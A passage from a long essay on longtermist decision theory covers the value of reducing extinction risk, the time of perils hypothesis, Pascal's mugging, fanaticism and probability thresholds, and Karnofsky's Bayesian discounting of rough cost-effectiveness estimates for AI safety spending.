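(value on Earth + value per star × number of stars reached by year *t*) × *e*^(−*rt*)

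Here *r* is the annual rate of events that cancel the benefit, and *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that none has happened by year *t*. Such an event could be a later extinction or the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place anyway.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. Halving *r* doubles the average time the benefit lasts. Settlers reach eight times as many stars in twice the time, so the total value rises about sixteenfold.

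Tarsney finds that preventing extinction is the better use of the money if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. If people never leave Earth, the threshold is 0.000000012 a year, or about one in a million per century.

Thorstad thinks a tenth of the speed of light is much too fast, because settlers have little reason to leave a new planet until it becomes crowded. He optimistically supposes this takes a thousand years. With about five light years between stars, settlement then advances at 0.005 times the speed of light. This lowers the threshold to 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.15% per century. Thorstad says that with this slower settlement, the health programme does 500 times as much good as preventing extinction at Tarsney's original threshold, but the model gives nearly 5,000.

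A roughly ninefold fall in *r* is enough to make up for settlers advancing 20 times more slowly, even though they reach only 1/8,000 as many stars by any given date.

The result depends just as much on how far the money reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that $1 million lowers the risk this century by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure for a thousand years. Tarsney also considers a larger reduction of 1 in 10 billion. With that reduction, and if the Solar System eventually supports 100 times as much value as Earth does today, preventing extinction is the better choice as long as *r* is below about 0.6% a year, even if nobody ever settles another star.

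### Is humanity living through a time of perils?

*High risk, low reward* identifies the time of perils hypothesis as a way to believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. The hypothesis is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that civilisations pass through such a period after they become able to destroy themselves and before they learn to avoid doing so.

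Suppose the dangerous period lasts for *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, followed by a safe future worth *V*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its level is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. In the second part, *fr* is the fall in this century's risk and (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life.

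| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger never ends, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. The hypothesis can therefore make prevention 1,600 times more valuable, but only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls very low. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach safety, whatever people do now.

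Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in this way. People usually attribute today's high risk to new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that their account lacks detail. He argues that even if all countries began to act as one, each of the largest countries would care about at most twenty times as many people as it does now, which is too small a change to cut the risk by a factor of thousands.

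In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pandemics think it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but most people who think the risk is high believe societies spend far too little.

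Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that controls the whole Earth and then fails to defeat "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that can manage every other risk. He leaves this argument out because it raises too many further questions. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, relies partly on this possibility. It also distinguishes risks that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that people face once, during a transition. If superintelligent AI is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, little danger from it may remain. Using a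 constant *r* means counting AI as a new threat in every century.

This is a good objection to treating AI risk as constant, but surviving one transition doesn't remove the other risks. A single system powerful enough to remove them could also go wrong permanently, for example by entrenching a bad government, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Averaging over different levels of risk

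Nobody has to be confident in the time of perils hypothesis for it to matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is worth five centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 1,000 centuries

Almost all of that comes from the less likely case. Averaging the two risks first gives about 18% per century, which implies a future of only 5.6 centuries. That method is wrong because the value of the future depends on 1/*r*, which is very large when *r* is small.

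The same reasoning applies to annual discount rates. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which implies that humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that this is too pessimistic because nobody knows that the rate is constant, and suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. Even with a 0.5% chance, surviving this century would be worth about 55 centuries, eleven times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20% per century.

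Thorstad has replied that how much value the hypothesis adds depends on how far and how soon the risk falls. A 10% chance that it falls to 1% per century, rather than to 0.01%, raises the value only from 5 centuries to 14.5. A 10% chance of reaching safety after another 50 dangerous centuries adds almost nothing. He also argues that longtermists can't keep answering objections by conceding a few factors of ten each time. If doubts about the time of perils lower their estimates by between three and ten factors of ten, they have much less room for doubts about whether the future will be good or whether a project will work.

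### Do the replies depend on tiny probabilities?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's corrections are far too small to matter. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to almost zero, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe would survive long enough to do it. Together these make prevention 100 times less valuable. On population, he supposes a 1% chance that people will try to fill the space available to them, which reduces the expected number of future lives by only another factor of 100.

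Those chances are not tiny, and they are a reasonable reply to anyone who treats high risk or a shrinking population as certain. But the size of the future he multiplies them by is much more speculative. He gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate of 10^52 future lives, and calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by 10^−20 would create 10^28 expected lives. That calculation depends on a combined chance of 10^−24, before he applies either factor of 100. He also appeals to the possibility of infinite value, which raises the same problem as Weitzman's infinite losses.

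Most of the very large estimates assume digital minds that run as software, because a star could power far more of them than the number of people its planets could feed. Thorstad accepts that digital minds weaken his demographic objection. Their designers could program them to value expansion, so they might fill the available space when humans would not. He adds that anyone whose estimate relies on digital minds may have to put their safety ahead of human welfare. It is also unclear whether such minds are possible, or whether their lives would be good.

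Tarsney tests how little confidence in a large future his conclusion requires. He gives interstellar settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million per year. Preventing extinction then does at least 47 times as much good as the health programme. Adding small chances of much faster settlement and of stars that each support 10^25 digital lives raises this to more than 100 billion times as much.

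Tarsney is uneasy about this result. His $1 million has only a 2 × 10^−14 chance of saving humanity, and most of the benefit comes from futures that are unlikely. He thinks the case could depend on a combined probability of 10^−18 or less. On more optimistic assumptions about what the money achieves and about humanity's prospects, he thinks it could be 10^−8 or more. Part of the difference is the size of the budget, because a government that spends a million times as much has a much better chance of changing the outcome.

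Whether the argument again relies on tiny probabilities therefore depends on how likely lasting safety is. With a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion saves a life for about $12, and the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe and a safe future follows is about one in a million. If the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, the cost stays at about $2,500 per life. That cost would halve only if the safe future were worth five million centuries like this one, and the chance that the money would lead to that future would be 1 in 100 billion.

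## Should a minute chance of an enormous gain decide what to do?

A case for spending money that depends on a chance of 1 in 100 billion is sound only if people should act on chances that small. Expected value implies that they should when the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. It holds that for any modest certain good and any probability above zero, there is a prize so large that the chance of it is better. Pascal's mugging is the best-known reason to doubt this view.

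### Two muggings

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets represent arrows in a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3^3^3...) containing about 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but it takes only six characters to write.

Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities in which a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest description gets longer. Adding one more arrow barely lengthens the description, so it barely lowers the probability, but it enormously increases the number of victims.

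An obvious reply is that the stranger is about as likely to kill people because somebody paid as because somebody refused. If the two chances were exactly equal, they would cancel out. But Yudkowsky pointed out that with so many lives at stake, even a minute difference would decide the matter.

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* needs much smaller numbers. The mugger first promises to repay double the contents of Pascal's wallet, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely. As long as the offer is ordinary money, Pascal can lower the probability as fast as the mugger raises the amount. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that could deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep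 his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected value of the offer is therefore 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet is worth.

Pascal pays the mugger because he weighs each payoff by its probability, however small, values every extra day of life as much as the last, and doesn't lower the probability further when the mugger promises more. Each of the main ways to resist the mugger involves giving up one of these habits.

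### A chain of good swaps

The same problem arises without a dishonest stranger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving ten years. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999.

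| Swaps accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each swap gives up a thousandth of the chance of winning for a prize ten times as large, which looks like an excellent trade. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. There are three possible responses:

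- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse one of the swaps. At some point in the chain, a slight fall in the chance of winning then outweighs any increase in the prize, no matter how large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- Agree that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. Preferences of this kind are non-transitive.

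Changing the numbers doesn't change the conclusion. If each swap cut the chance by a millionth, the chain would be longer but would still end with a minute chance of an enormous gain.

Non-transitive preferences make it hard to choose at all. Suppose someone thinks every swap is an improvement but prefers the first ticket to the last. If the devil laid out all 50,001 tickets, they would prefer another ticket to whichever one they picked. They would also pay a cent for each swap and another cent to get the first ticket back, so they would end up where they started but about $500 poorer.

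Timidity may seem acceptable when only one person's lifespan is at stake, since many people would be content with a few thousand years. Tomi Francis, in a summary of the paper, points out that it is much harder to accept when each swap saves ten times as many lives. A timid rescuer would at some point refuse to save ten times, or even a trillion times, as many people because the chance of success was a thousandth lower.

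Timidity also makes choices depend on events they can't affect. Suppose a timid rescuer thinks a 50.05% chance of saving a billion people is at least as good as a 50% chance of saving any larger number. In a distant galaxy, somebody else's rescue attempt has a 50% chance of saving a billion people. The timid rescuer has two options, and the table shows how many people survive in each case.

| | Distant rescue succeeds (50%) | Distant rescue fails, case 1 (0.05%) | Distant rescue fails, case 2 (49.95%) |
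|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 billion there | 1 billion here | None |
| Option B | 1 billion there and 1 trillion here | None | None |

In the rescuer's own galaxy, option B saves a thousand times as many people as option A, with a thousand times the probability. But across both galaxies, A gives a 50.05% chance of saving a billion people and B gives a 50% chance of saving a trillion plus a billion, so the timid rescuer has no reason to prefer B. If the distant rescuers had stayed at home, B would clearly have been better.

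Fanaticism also has problems, and the St Petersburg gamble is the standard example. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 years of life if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on for ever), so the total is infinite. A fanatic who maximises expected years should prefer the gamble to any fixed number of years. But every possible result is a fixed number of years, so a fanatic who won a million years would want to give them up for another go, and would know this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that even fanatics who reject expected value can't avoid problems of this kind without giving up other very plausible principles.

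Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, and could use their resources to build a utopia. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything searching for infinite value instead, while becoming increasingly certain that they would never find it.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

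Most people who accept fanatical conclusions do so only because expected value implies them. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* tries to support fanaticism without assuming expected value. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist.

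Wilkinson grants that almost everyone's intuition favours the bednets, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. The study is a good reason to doubt people's sense of the difference between small probabilities, but a weaker reason to accept fanaticism, because the deathbed example states its probabilities clearly and the last ticket still seems a terrible choice.

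His most interesting argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is poorly understood. If fanaticism is false, there is some safe option, such as saving one life for certain, and some probability so small that no prize offered at that probability is better. He then adds to both options the unknown amount of good and bad that happened in the Indus Valley. If the uncertainty about that amount is wide enough, and the risky prize large enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Such an option "stochastically dominates" the other, and even most critics of expected value agree that it is better.

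But suppose archaeologists then discovered exactly how much good and bad had happened there. Whatever they found, the known past would add the same amount to both options, so it shouldn't affect the choice, and the risky option would no longer be better. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to prefer the risky option now, knowing they would stop preferring it if they learned more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

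Wilkinson argues against his opponents from the principle that nobody should prefer an option if they would stop preferring it whatever they learned. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanaticism is also inconsistent with this principle. The example uses two separate St Petersburg gambles, the second of which always pays one year more than the usual prize. The second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once the second gamble has been played, it pays some finite number of years, and a fanatic would rather have the unplayed first gamble than any finite number of years.

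Russell raises a similar difficulty for the argument about distant galaxies, which assumes that what happens far away should never affect which option is better here. Let gamble *W* create 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and let *X* and *Y* each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same chances. *W* is clearly better than *X* or *Y*. Now suppose a separate coin flip links the three gambles. If the coin lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many as *W*. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. *X* and *Y* each still create 1, 3, 7, … lives with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛, …, but together they always create twice as many lives as *W*. If distant events never mattered, *W* in both galaxies would have to be better than *X* in one and *Y* in the other, even though the total number of lives is always the same.

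Both replies use gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell shows that weaker versions of the principles, some restricted to finite cases, still support fanaticism. He finds these versions less compelling because it is hard to explain why the principles should hold only in such cases. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson has since defended the argument's premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Russell's results remove much of fanaticism's appeal as a tidy view that anyone who reasons consistently must accept, though they don't refute it.

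### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to resist the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it in the past dozen years. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people of that age ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton thinks people may set their own thresholds, within reason.

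Monton argues that people live only once, so they don't get enough attempts for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and if enough of them take long shots, some will eventually succeed. That is a good answer for chances of one in a million, but it doesn't help with the mugger. If all eight billion people on Earth accepted separate bets at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the chance of even one win would be less than one in a million.

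Smith argues that because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, any reasonable rule must let people treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore probabilities twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually probabilities of any size. Smith's preferred version also lets the threshold vary. When a choice has only finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, so the rule may not justify refusing the mugger.

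A fixed threshold would stop him, but it creates an odd boundary. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each of the first 9,205 swaps in the deathbed example is an improvement. The next swap lowers the chance of winning from just above the threshold to just below it, which makes the ticket worthless.

A more serious problem is that whether a risk seems small enough to ignore depends on how people describe it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will go extinct this century. The century has about 36,500 days, so the chance of extinction on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million, below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Someone who considered each day separately would ignore the risk every day, and so would ignore the whole 1%. Dividing the risk by cause has the same effect, since "a pandemic" can become a list of thousands of possible viruses.

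Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. Treating extinction on each day as a separate outcome no longer matters, because extinction on a Tuesday or a Wednesday is about equally bad and the probabilities count together.

Extinction might not be the worst possible outcome. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction is 1 in 20,000, and the chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering, is 1 in 1,000. The chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is then above the threshold, so extinction counts.

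Tail discounting still has a threshold, so a chance of saving 10^80 lives that falls a trillionth of a percent below it is no better than a chance of saving one life that is slightly above it. Tail discounting also allows bets on chances just above the threshold, which are almost as unlikely to succeed as the ones it rules out. A vague threshold might soften both problems, but it would make the rule less useful for deciding close cases.

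### Putting a ceiling on value

Another response is to deny that value can grow without limit, which lets Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet without ignoring any probability. Economists often model this with a bounded utility function, in which each further gain adds less than the one before and the total never passes a fixed ceiling. If no number of extra happy days could be worth more than a trillion ordinary ones, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any number of them is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day.

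Putting a ceiling on value is the most mathematically orderly way to avoid fanaticism. Russell notes that, unlike fanaticism, it is consistent with the principle about learning more that Wilkinson used. But it implies strange choices near the ceiling, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, option A gives 10^10 years of happy life and option B gives 10^80. If tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. If 10^10 years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can make B the worse choice.

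A ceiling on the value of the whole world would also make the good people can do today depend on how well things went in the past. If the total were already close to the ceiling, ending extreme poverty would hardly matter. A ceiling on good outcomes also doesn't address threats like the one in Yudkowsky's version. That would require a limit on how bad things can get, so that at some point another billion people in agony would make the world almost no worse, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to believe.

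It is also hard to be certain that a ceiling exists. Suppose someone is 99% confident that it does, and averages the values the two views assign to each outcome, weighted by confidence. The average has no ceiling, because 1% of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited, so this person acts like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a reason either to take fanaticism more seriously or to find another way of dealing with moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true.

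The value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how much the future can be worth, and on how high that limit is. Bostrom valued a 10^−8 reduction in risk at 100 million lives. If the future can't be worth more than a trillion lives, the same reduction is worth at most 10,000, which is still far more than the 80 lives it would save on average among people alive today.

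### Doubting claims of vast influence

One can also multiply probabilities by values without limit but hold that the mugger's claim becomes less probable as it grows. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require enormous computation, but he called this a hack. Such a penalty would also count against ordinary astronomy, because a painted backdrop takes much less computation than real galaxies.

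The economist Robin Hanson made a more promising suggestion in a comment on the post, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's Mugging* cites. He proposed that there is little correlation between what a random person claims to be able to bring about and situations in which many people get hurt. One way to develop the idea is to note that if one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so the prior probability of being that person is at most about 1/*N*. Multiplying this by *N* lives gives at most about one life, however large a number the mugger names, and the evidence that he is lying reduces the figure much further.

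This explains better than a threshold does why the mugging feels like a trick. But if the penalty is strict, no evidence could overcome it. Suppose the mugger claims that 10^100 lives are at stake, then opens a portal and leads his victim through it to meet some of them. Most people would start to believe him. But under the penalty, they would need evidence 10^100 times more likely if he were honest than if they were hallucinating, and human senses are nowhere near that reliable.

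The penalty is much milder for work on extinction. If 10^16 people will live in the future and the eight billion alive today jointly determine whether they do, roughly one person in a million has this kind of influence. Ordinary evidence can overcome odds of a million to one. People have excellent evidence that they are living in this century, but much weaker evidence that this century will settle humanity's future. A related approach, statistical shrinkage, lowers any rough estimate of a large benefit.

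### Are real projects like the mugging?

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, a 2018 series of posts, Daniel Kokotajlo finds that some approaches to tiny probabilities undermine the case for projects to protect the far future and others don't, and that all of these approaches are controversial. But he thinks it is hard to find a well-motivated rule that counts against these projects without also counting against ordinary behaviour, such as wearing seat belts, voting and making nuclear reactors safer.

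If a driver has a one-in-a-million chance of needing a seat belt on each trip, the chance of needing it at least once in 50,000 trips is about 5%. Seat belts, like airline safety rules, guard against a risk that recurs. Someone who donates once to an AI safety project does not get 50,000 attempts, so the comparison depends on also counting what other people do.

Petra Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, asks whether someone who ignores small probabilities can still give priority to the far future. According to a summary of the paper, she rejects three arguments that they can't. The first is that existential risks are too unlikely to matter. She replies that most estimates of the risk this century are above any reasonable threshold for ignoring it. She also argues that a simple threshold gives no clear answer, because risks can be split or combined, and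 that tail discounting doesn't ignore extinction.

Another is that the future is too small without unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen compares several uses of $10,000. Giving it to a malaria charity saves 2.5 lives. The table shows how many future people there would have to be for the same donation to save as many lives by reducing extinction risk.

| Use of $10,000 | Fall in the probability of extinction this century | Future people needed to match 2.5 lives |
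|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

If the population settles at 11 billion and humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical hominin species, there will be about 140 trillion future people. That is enough for AI safety and pandemic prevention to compete with malaria nets, but not enough for asteroid detection. AI safety needs less than three centuries' worth of people, and even the pessimistic projection of 20 to 30 billion more births comes close to the number required. The case for AI safety therefore doesn't depend on galactic civilisations, provided that the estimate of what the money achieves is roughly right.

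The last reason is harder to answer because a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference is far below any threshold anyone has proposed. A donor who ignores small probabilities should apparently ignore it. Kosonen replies, as one of Thornley's readers did, that small contributions can add up. If a million people each had a cheap interceptor with a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping an asteroid, together they would almost certainly succeed, but nobody would launch if each person ignored their own small chance. She concludes that people may have to consider the chance that the whole group succeeds.

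A commenter on the summary objects that a utilitarian has no obvious reason to count the group's chance of success. One donor can't choose what everyone else does, so that chance isn't a feature of any option the donor has. Rule utilitarians, who follow whatever rules would work best if everyone adopted them, do have such a reason, but many people who discount small probabilities aren't rule utilitarians. The asteroid example may instead be a reason to stop ignoring small probabilities, since ordinary expected value reasoning supports launching without any special rule about groups.

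Even the group's chance may be too small. Kosonen relies on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's threshold but a tenth of Buffon's. If the baseline risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

### Which conclusions about AI spending depend on the dispute?

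The table applies the two historical thresholds to estimates from the debate about AI.

| Event | Probability | Ignored at Condorcet's threshold? | Ignored at Buffon's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (median superforecaster) | 1 in 260 | No | No |
| $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe, if the baseline risk is 5% | 1 in 2,000 | No | No |
| $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe, if the baseline risk is 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
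| $1 billion averts a catastrophe (baseline risk 0.1%) and a long, safe future follows | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |
| One career averts a catastrophe (Hazem's cautious figures) | 1 in 25–50 million | Yes | Yes |
| $10,000 averts an AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Yes | Yes |

A government deciding whether to take AI risk seriously doesn't need to settle the dispute about fanaticism. On most estimates the risk is well above both thresholds, and if the baseline risk is 5%, the effect of a large programme is well above them too. At that baseline, spending $1 billion saves lives at about $250 each, counting only people alive today, so the case for the programme doesn't depend on an astronomically large future. A bounded utility function wouldn't change this result unless its ceiling were so low that saving a few million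 people was hardly better than saving a few thousand. People can still reject the programme because they doubt it would work, but that is a disagreement about the evidence, not about how to treat tiny probabilities.

The dispute matters more for one person's career or donation. Someone who applies a threshold to their own chance of making a difference will probably ignore AI safety, along with voting in most national elections. But a person can reject that rule without accepting fanaticism. They can act on a chance of 1 in 50 million, because its expected value is 160 lives among people alive today, and still refuse to act on a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

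The conclusions that depend on fanaticism are those that multiply a minute probability by an enormous future. Bentham's Bulldog's calculation, with its combined chance of 10^−24, is one example. Tarsney's estimates may be another. He concludes that longtermists may have to accept either this kind of reasoning or some factual claims that are believable but far from obvious. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging and has spent most of his career warning about AI, has written that people worried about existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of large impacts. He thinks some ways of reducing the risk have a reasonable chance of working.

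The claim that the exact probability of an AI catastrophe hardly matters, so long as it is above zero, also depends on fanaticism. But if any chance of a large enough gain is sufficient, positronium research might take priority over AI safety, and an even less likely project with an even larger gain might take priority over both. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that fanatics could still end up protecting humanity, because a surviving civilisation is better placed to find infinite value if it exists. A fanatic who accepted this would fund AI safety mainly to improve the chance of finding infinite value, and would stop as soon as something else seemed slightly more likely to achieve that.

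## How far should rough estimates of enormous benefits be trusted?

Someone who refuses to bet on tiny probabilities can still be misled by an expected value calculation, because its inputs may be badly wrong. Donors have to decide how far to trust published estimates of the cost of reducing AI risk, which differ by a factor of thousands but mostly make AI safety look like an excellent use of money.

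In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised people who guess at each input, multiply the guesses together, and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. They often admit that the result is rough, but say it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this was no defence, because extremely effective projects are rare. When a rough estimate comes out extremely high, a large error is often more likely than a project that really is that effective.

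He compares a new restaurant that has three online reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by using a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. That formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

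### Combining an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky's general method starts from a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects usually do, formed before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the two combine as follows:

posterior mean = (error variance × prior mean + prior variance × estimate) ÷ (error variance + prior variance)

The posterior mean is the expected value after combining the prior with the estimate. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

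Suppose projects of some kind usually do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that a new project does 1,000 units, but the error has a standard deviation of 1,000 too. The posterior mean is

(1,000,000 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 1.001

The estimate has almost no effect on the answer. If the estimate's error were only 10, the answer would be 10.9, and if the error were 1, it would be 500.5.

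Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. He set the prior mean at 0 and assumed that a claim of size *X* has an error of size *X*, since an unsupported claim could easily be worth zero. The posterior mean is then *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of a million is worth about a millionth, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. If someone instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the mugger is lying and divides his promise by 10,000, the mugger can cancel the discount by promising 10,000 times as much.

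The result depends on how fast the error grows. In a comment on Karnofsky's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested half the claim or its square root as alternatives. If the error is half the claim, the posterior mean peaks at 1 instead of 0.5 and then falls. If the error is the square root of the claim, the mean keeps rising but never passes 1. The mugger therefore still fails under both alternatives, as long as the prior is a bell curve.

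### How much depends on the shape of the prior

A bell curve is a poor description of how much good charities do. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on the same post that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity less than a one in 100 billion chance of being seven standard deviations better than the median. Someone who used it as their prior would think it more likely that the evidence for vaccines was a hoax than that vaccines were so much better than other charity.

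Karnofsky agreed that nobody should take a bell curve for lives saved literally, and suggested using one for the logarithm instead. On this scale, 1 unit of good becomes 0, 10 becomes 1 and 1,000 becomes 3. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of projects do between a tenth and ten times as much good as the typical one. Now add an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, which means that the estimate of 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The formula gives

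(4 × 0 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 0.6

and 10^0.6 is about 4. The adjustment still cuts the estimate from 1,000 to 4, but the bell curve for the good itself cut it to 1.001.

The 4 is a median, however, and expected value is a mean. The distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but a project ten times better than the median gains far more value than a project ten times worse loses, so the mean is higher, at about 33. Even before anyone makes an estimate, the mean is about 14, because a few excellent projects pull up the average. A donor who used the median would underestimate the expected value by a factor of about eight.

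The change of scale also makes the donor vulnerable to the mugger again. If the error stays at 2, every extra zero in the mugger's promise raises the resulting estimate by a factor of about 1.6, so a large enough promise outweighs anything else. To prevent this, the donor has to treat the promise as less certain as the number grows, which is reasonable for a bare assertion but less so for a calculation based on evidence.

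Ord thought that even the logarithmic version made outstanding successes too unlikely, citing smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution in farming. The logarithmic version also leaves out projects that do harm, a serious omission for AI safety work that might backfire. A power law would allow for more outstanding successes, but if its tail is heavy enough, the expected value of a project becomes infinite, as expected losses can.

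### Choosing the project with the highest estimate

Donors usually compare several projects and fund whichever looks best. The estimate for the chosen project therefore tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how large it can be.

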